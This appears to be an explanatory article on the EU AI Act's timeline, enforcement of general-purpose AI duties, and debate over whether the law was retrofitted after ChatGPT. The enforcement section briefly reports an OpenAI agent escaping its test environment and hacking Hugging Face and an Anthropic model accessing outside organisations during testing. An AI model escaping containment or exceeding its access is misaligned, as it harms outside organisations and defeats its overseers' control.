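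| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; the Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties and fine providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by older generative systems; bans on AI-made intimate material without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
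| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

As of December 2026, the provisions on GPAI models and generated content are largely in force, but the rules for high-risk systems, which were central to the Commission's 2021 proposal, are not. A developer of large language models therefore currently has more obligations under the Act than a company selling software that ranks job applications.

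### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise providers for breaching the GPAI duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission began using these powers that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked unnamed leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests followed several incidents at AI companies over the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In another, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

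By October the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about these breaches. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules". The requests she described covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

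Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine against any GPAI provider.

The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale. If they were, the developers already had duties under Article 55 and would find it harder to argue that the law does not cover the tests. If the exemption covers every internal test,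 Chapter V will barely apply to accidents before release, however much damage they do outside the laboratory.

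## How the claim spread, and the argument that the law was retrofitted

About three months after ChatGPT's release, journalists began writing that it had overtaken the AI Act. In March 2023, Volpicelli (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, on the news site Politico, that the technology was sending European rule-makers "back to the drawing board". The news agency AFP used the same phrase on 22 March, in a report that Firstpost published as *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023).

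Both were right about Parliament, where the two lead negotiators had just shown colleagues a plan for extra duties on general-purpose AI, but less accurate about the Council, whose general approach already covered such systems. After its opening paragraphs, the AFP report also showed that the problem was older than ChatGPT, quoting Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who recalled an early recommendation to regulate AI systems with "a range of uses".

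The European Conservative drew on Politico's report and went further, writing that the rulebook seemed "to have become outdated before it even turned into law". The same article described the lead negotiators' proposal to add text generators to the high-risk list, so lawmakers were still updating the bill.

The regulatory news service MLex disputed Politico's account within days. Its *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023), published on 17 March, pointed out that governments had been debating such systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but agreed that the April 2021 draft did not address general-purpose AI. It mainly warned that politicians would rewrite the law for every new fad, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that a law adapted this way "will be outdated immediately". Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, had told a parliamentary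 hearing that the EU would not regulate ChatGPT because it was only one application. MLex noted that his assurances about existing rules seemed to concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act.

### A description that outlived the bill

In early 2023 the AI Act was still a bill, and its best-known version was the April 2021 draft. Writers could fairly say that this draft barely covered the models behind ChatGPT, and Reuters made the point memorable by reporting that the word "chatbot" appeared only once in its 108 pages. The description became misleading when people repeated it without saying which text they meant.

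Some versions of the claim were predictions. In May 2023, Brussels Signal's *EU law makers are struggling to keep up with artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted an interviewee who said the Act would be outdated "the very same day it is finally approved". This was a view about the speed of technology, so no wording in the Act could have disproved it. It appeared alongside news that two committees had approved Parliament's new rules.

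Other versions got the history wrong. *The EU AI Act*, published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in November 2023, said that "a significant hole" in the Commission's draft was discovered after ChatGPT's release. The hole was real, but researchers and campaigners had described it to the Commission in August 2021, fifteen months before the release. The Harvard page also credited "fortunate timing", because ChatGPT appeared while Parliament was still deliberating. The timing helps to explain Parliament's tougher duties, but not the rules that the Council had drafted before ChatGPT's release.

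After negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, careful critics stopped saying that the law ignored generative AI and said instead that it treated the subject as an afterthought. The following January, Haber (2024), the chief executive of the AI security company Lakera, wrote in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* that the Act covered generative AI through "a comparatively small addendum to the original framework". That is a fair description of the addendum's length, since Chapter V takes up six of the final law's 113 articles. It is a less fair description of its importance, because those articles bind the developers of the most widely used models.

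The law professor Thibault Schrepel made an academic version of this argument in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review in November 2025. He wrote that the Act's risk-based approach "collapsed" when ChatGPT appeared and that policymakers had to add a layer based on capabilities. They did add one, but "collapsed" is too strong, because the final Act keeps the risk classes and still classifies hiring tools as high-risk.

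Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, made a narrower and more accurate version of the claim. He wrote that the original drafters had not anticipated the harm from tools that make sexual images of real people. The 2024 law did not specifically ban such tools, but the Omnibus has since added a ban.

On 24 September 2026, Nick Clegg, a former president of global affairs at Meta, spoke at a technology conference in Amsterdam. In The Next Web's headline, he called the Act a "dog's dinner" that was "built before ChatGPT". *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he actually said the Commission had proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers then retrofitted the bill when generative AI took off. He compared this to building a plane in flight. The headline's claim that the Act was built before ChatGPT is false of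 the 2024 law. Clegg got the order of events roughly right, though he left out the Council's work before ChatGPT. He assumed that the law does cover generative AI, and his complaint was about how well the additions fit.

### The criticisms of 2023

Two early critiques explain why the additions might fit badly. One, *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023), came out in February, and the research programme AlgoSoc reposted it in April. It discusses the bill as amended by the Council, which already covered general-purpose AI.

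They argued that generative systems differ from older AI in having no fixed context of use and reaching enormous numbers of people. This left lawmakers with a dilemma. If the high-risk rules applied only once somebody used a system in a sensitive area, they would come too late, because biased or unlawfully collected training data would already have affected many products. If the rules applied to every system that somebody might use that way, they would cover nearly all generative AI, including harmless uses. Providers could also escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions.

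Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a separate "general-risk category" with duties designed for such systems. They also wanted the largest providers to monitor systemic risks regularly, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms, and regulators to check the contract terms that developers impose on users. OpenAI, for instance, had its own list of riskier uses, such as therapy and news, that only partly matched the Act's.

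Marcus (2023) made a similar argument in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to Deal with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Brussels think tank Bruegel after Parliament had proposed its rules for foundation models. He argued that the bill fit generative AI poorly because it was based on product law. He welcomed the duties Parliament proposed but thought that applying all of them to every developer would protect the market leaders from smaller rivals. He suggested applying the full duties only to "systemic" models, which regulators could identify by computing power, investment or number of downloads.

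The final Act answered most of these points:

| Request in 2023 | Made by | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| A separate category for general-purpose AI | Helberger and Diakopoulos | Met by Chapter V |
| Regular monitoring of systemic risks | Helberger and Diakopoulos | Largely met by Article 55, for the most capable models |
| Official checks on contract terms for users | Helberger and Diakopoulos | Mostly unmet |
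| Fairer treatment of people whose work trains models | Helberger and Diakopoulos | Partly met by the copyright policy and training summary; no right to payment |
| Lighter duties for less important models | Marcus | Met by the two tiers |
| Incident reporting and strong security for systemic models | Marcus | Met by Article 55 |
| Clearer copyright rules on training and royalties | Marcus | Unmet |

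The opt-out that Helberger and Diakopoulos criticised also lost most of its importance, because a developer's duties under Chapter V don't depend on what customers do with its model. Some of the chapter's rules resemble the Digital Services Act more than product safety law.

Some experts still thought the combination awkward. After the December 2023 deal, Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) repeated the objection about product law and cited one of the Act's architects in Parliament as saying that the mix of product safety and fundamental rights was not adapted to AI models.

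### The drafter's complaint

Gabriele Mazzini led the team that wrote the Commission's draft and has since become a critic of the law. In TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act*, he says that the chapter on GPAI models "would never have existed" without ChatGPT. This is plausible if he means only the rules on models, but it would be wrong about general-purpose AI as a whole, because the Council's provisions on GPAI systems predate ChatGPT. Mazzini (2025), his slides for a talk in Zurich, lists the regulation of foundation models among Parliament's main changes to the bill but not among the Council's.

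His account of the final months, given to the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025 and summarised in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, is more damaging. He described enormous time pressure and apocalyptic fears. The terms of the Parliament and the Commission were due to end in 2024, and everyone wanted to pass a law before then. Silicon Continent concludes that lawmakers "bolted" the new section onto a nearly finished bill without adapting the risk classes to it.

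The threshold for systemic risk shows the haste. Mazzini told Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, that negotiators had to decide "very quickly" how to separate the two tiers. They chose training computation because it was the only fairly clear criterion available. An American executive order of October 2023, which used the same measure, also strongly influenced them. TVBS News reports that Ho Chih-hsing, a legal scholar in Taiwan, questioned why GPT-4 should be tested as a systemic risk while GPT-3.5 is exempt. Any sharp threshold will separate some similar models, but this is less of a problem because the Commission can also classify models below it as posing a systemic risk.

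Some of the law's defects predate the late additions. TVBS News' examples of unclear wording include "substantial modification" of a system and a product's "safety components". Both terms were already in the April 2021 draft, which Mazzini's own team wrote. Silicon Continent, which is hostile to the Act, also accepts that the rush after ChatGPT cannot explain the high-risk categories or the crowded system of authorities.

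The Omnibus is further evidence. In 2026 the EU used it to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which came from the original design, but left the core GPAI articles alone. If the GPAI additions were the worst-fitting part of the law, one would expect them to need repair first. However, the GPAI duties were also easier to introduce, because many of them only require a developer to write documents.

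### Would a separate law have been better?

Clegg argued that lawmakers should have paused to see whether generative AI needed a different law, and said he had warned members of the European Parliament at the time. A separate law would have had the advantage of starting from models and their capabilities, with definitions written for that purpose. Another advantage is that lawmakers would not have been racing to finish an older bill. Silicon Continent likewise argues that lawmakers should have begun "a careful, separate process". Mazzini now doubts whether the EU should regulate AI technology at all and would rather have closed specific legal gaps.

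The main drawback of a separate law would have been delay. If the Commission had proposed one in March 2023 and negotiations had moved at the same speed as for the AI Act, the EU would have published it in about June 2026, roughly ten months after the AI Act's GPAI duties began to apply. A shorter bill might have passed faster, but the Commission would also have needed time to write it.

A separate law would still have had to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the firms that build on it, which is the hardest problem. Chapter V already works much like a separate law, with its own duties, tiers and enforcer, so splitting it off might have made little practical difference.

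Clegg had an interest in the question. He ran global affairs at Meta, a developer of large language models, while the EU was writing the rules for them, and left in early 2025. A pause would have delayed Meta's duties, and Meta later refused to sign the Code of Practice. He told the audience in Amsterdam that he no longer speaks for the company, and he is now a partner at the investment firm Hiro Capital. He also called for baseline standards of transparency, testing (though not necessarily before release) and accountability for every AI developer, much of which Chapter V already contains.

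### The copyright gap

In 2025, Axel Voss, the German MEP who had worked on a definition of general-purpose AI in 2022, pointed to a different gap. He told Parliament's legal affairs committee that the Commission should "urgently" assess whether copyright law was adequate for companies training generative models on existing works, according to Complete Music Update's *No copyright exception for AI training in European law says new report*. A study for the committee had found that the EU's exception for text and data mining was not designed for such training.

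That exception comes from the 2019 Copyright Directive, a separate law that does predate ChatGPT. The directive leaves unclear how far the exception covers generative training and whether authors should be paid, and the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs does not settle either question. Marcus had asked lawmakers to use the AI Act to amend the directive, but they did not.

Some dispute the need for new legislation. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) argued that Voss underestimated a copyright framework he had helped shape. But Parliament adopted his report on 10 March 2026 and urged the Commission to propose legislation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Axel Voss' Good Intention*. Eshaghi's *Regulating inputs, underestimating outcomes* (2026) adds that rules on training data cannot settle who owns a model's output or guarantee that the output is lawful.

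### Uuk's reply

Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, answered the critics two months before Clegg spoke. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) accepts that the April 2021 draft had a gap, but says that stakeholders pointed it out within months and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". On this view, Parliament and the Council revised the bill when the facts changed during negotiations, as a legislature should.

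The record supports most of this, although Uuk makes the process look smoother than it was. He treats Slovenia's November 2021 text as a first step towards special treatment for general-purpose AI, but that text exempted such systems. He also says little about the haste Mazzini describes.

Uuk also has an interest, since he helped to shape the provisions he is defending and his institute lobbied for them throughout the negotiations. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), for example, called for a strong Act as the trilogue began. The institute also published the open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, which Silicon Continent lists among the causes of the alarm in Brussels. The institute had warned about the gap early, and its letter later added to the pressure on lawmakers to fill it.

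Schrepel's more original argument is that the law should set measurable triggers for its own revision, such as a given number of reported incidents. The Act leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft and which can change without amending the law. The AI Office, with more than 125 staff, can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. Schrepel doubts that such arrangements are fast enough. *LLMs meet the AI Act* warns, by contrast, that lawmakers may revise the law too often as they try to keep up with each new technology.

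Uuk's answer works best where the Act already contains a duty and only the details need to change. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, similarly considered the existing rules adequate for AI agents that escape their developers' control. But a code can only explain how to meet an existing duty. New duties need the approval of Parliament and the Council, which is why the ban on "nudification" apps had to wait for the Omnibus.
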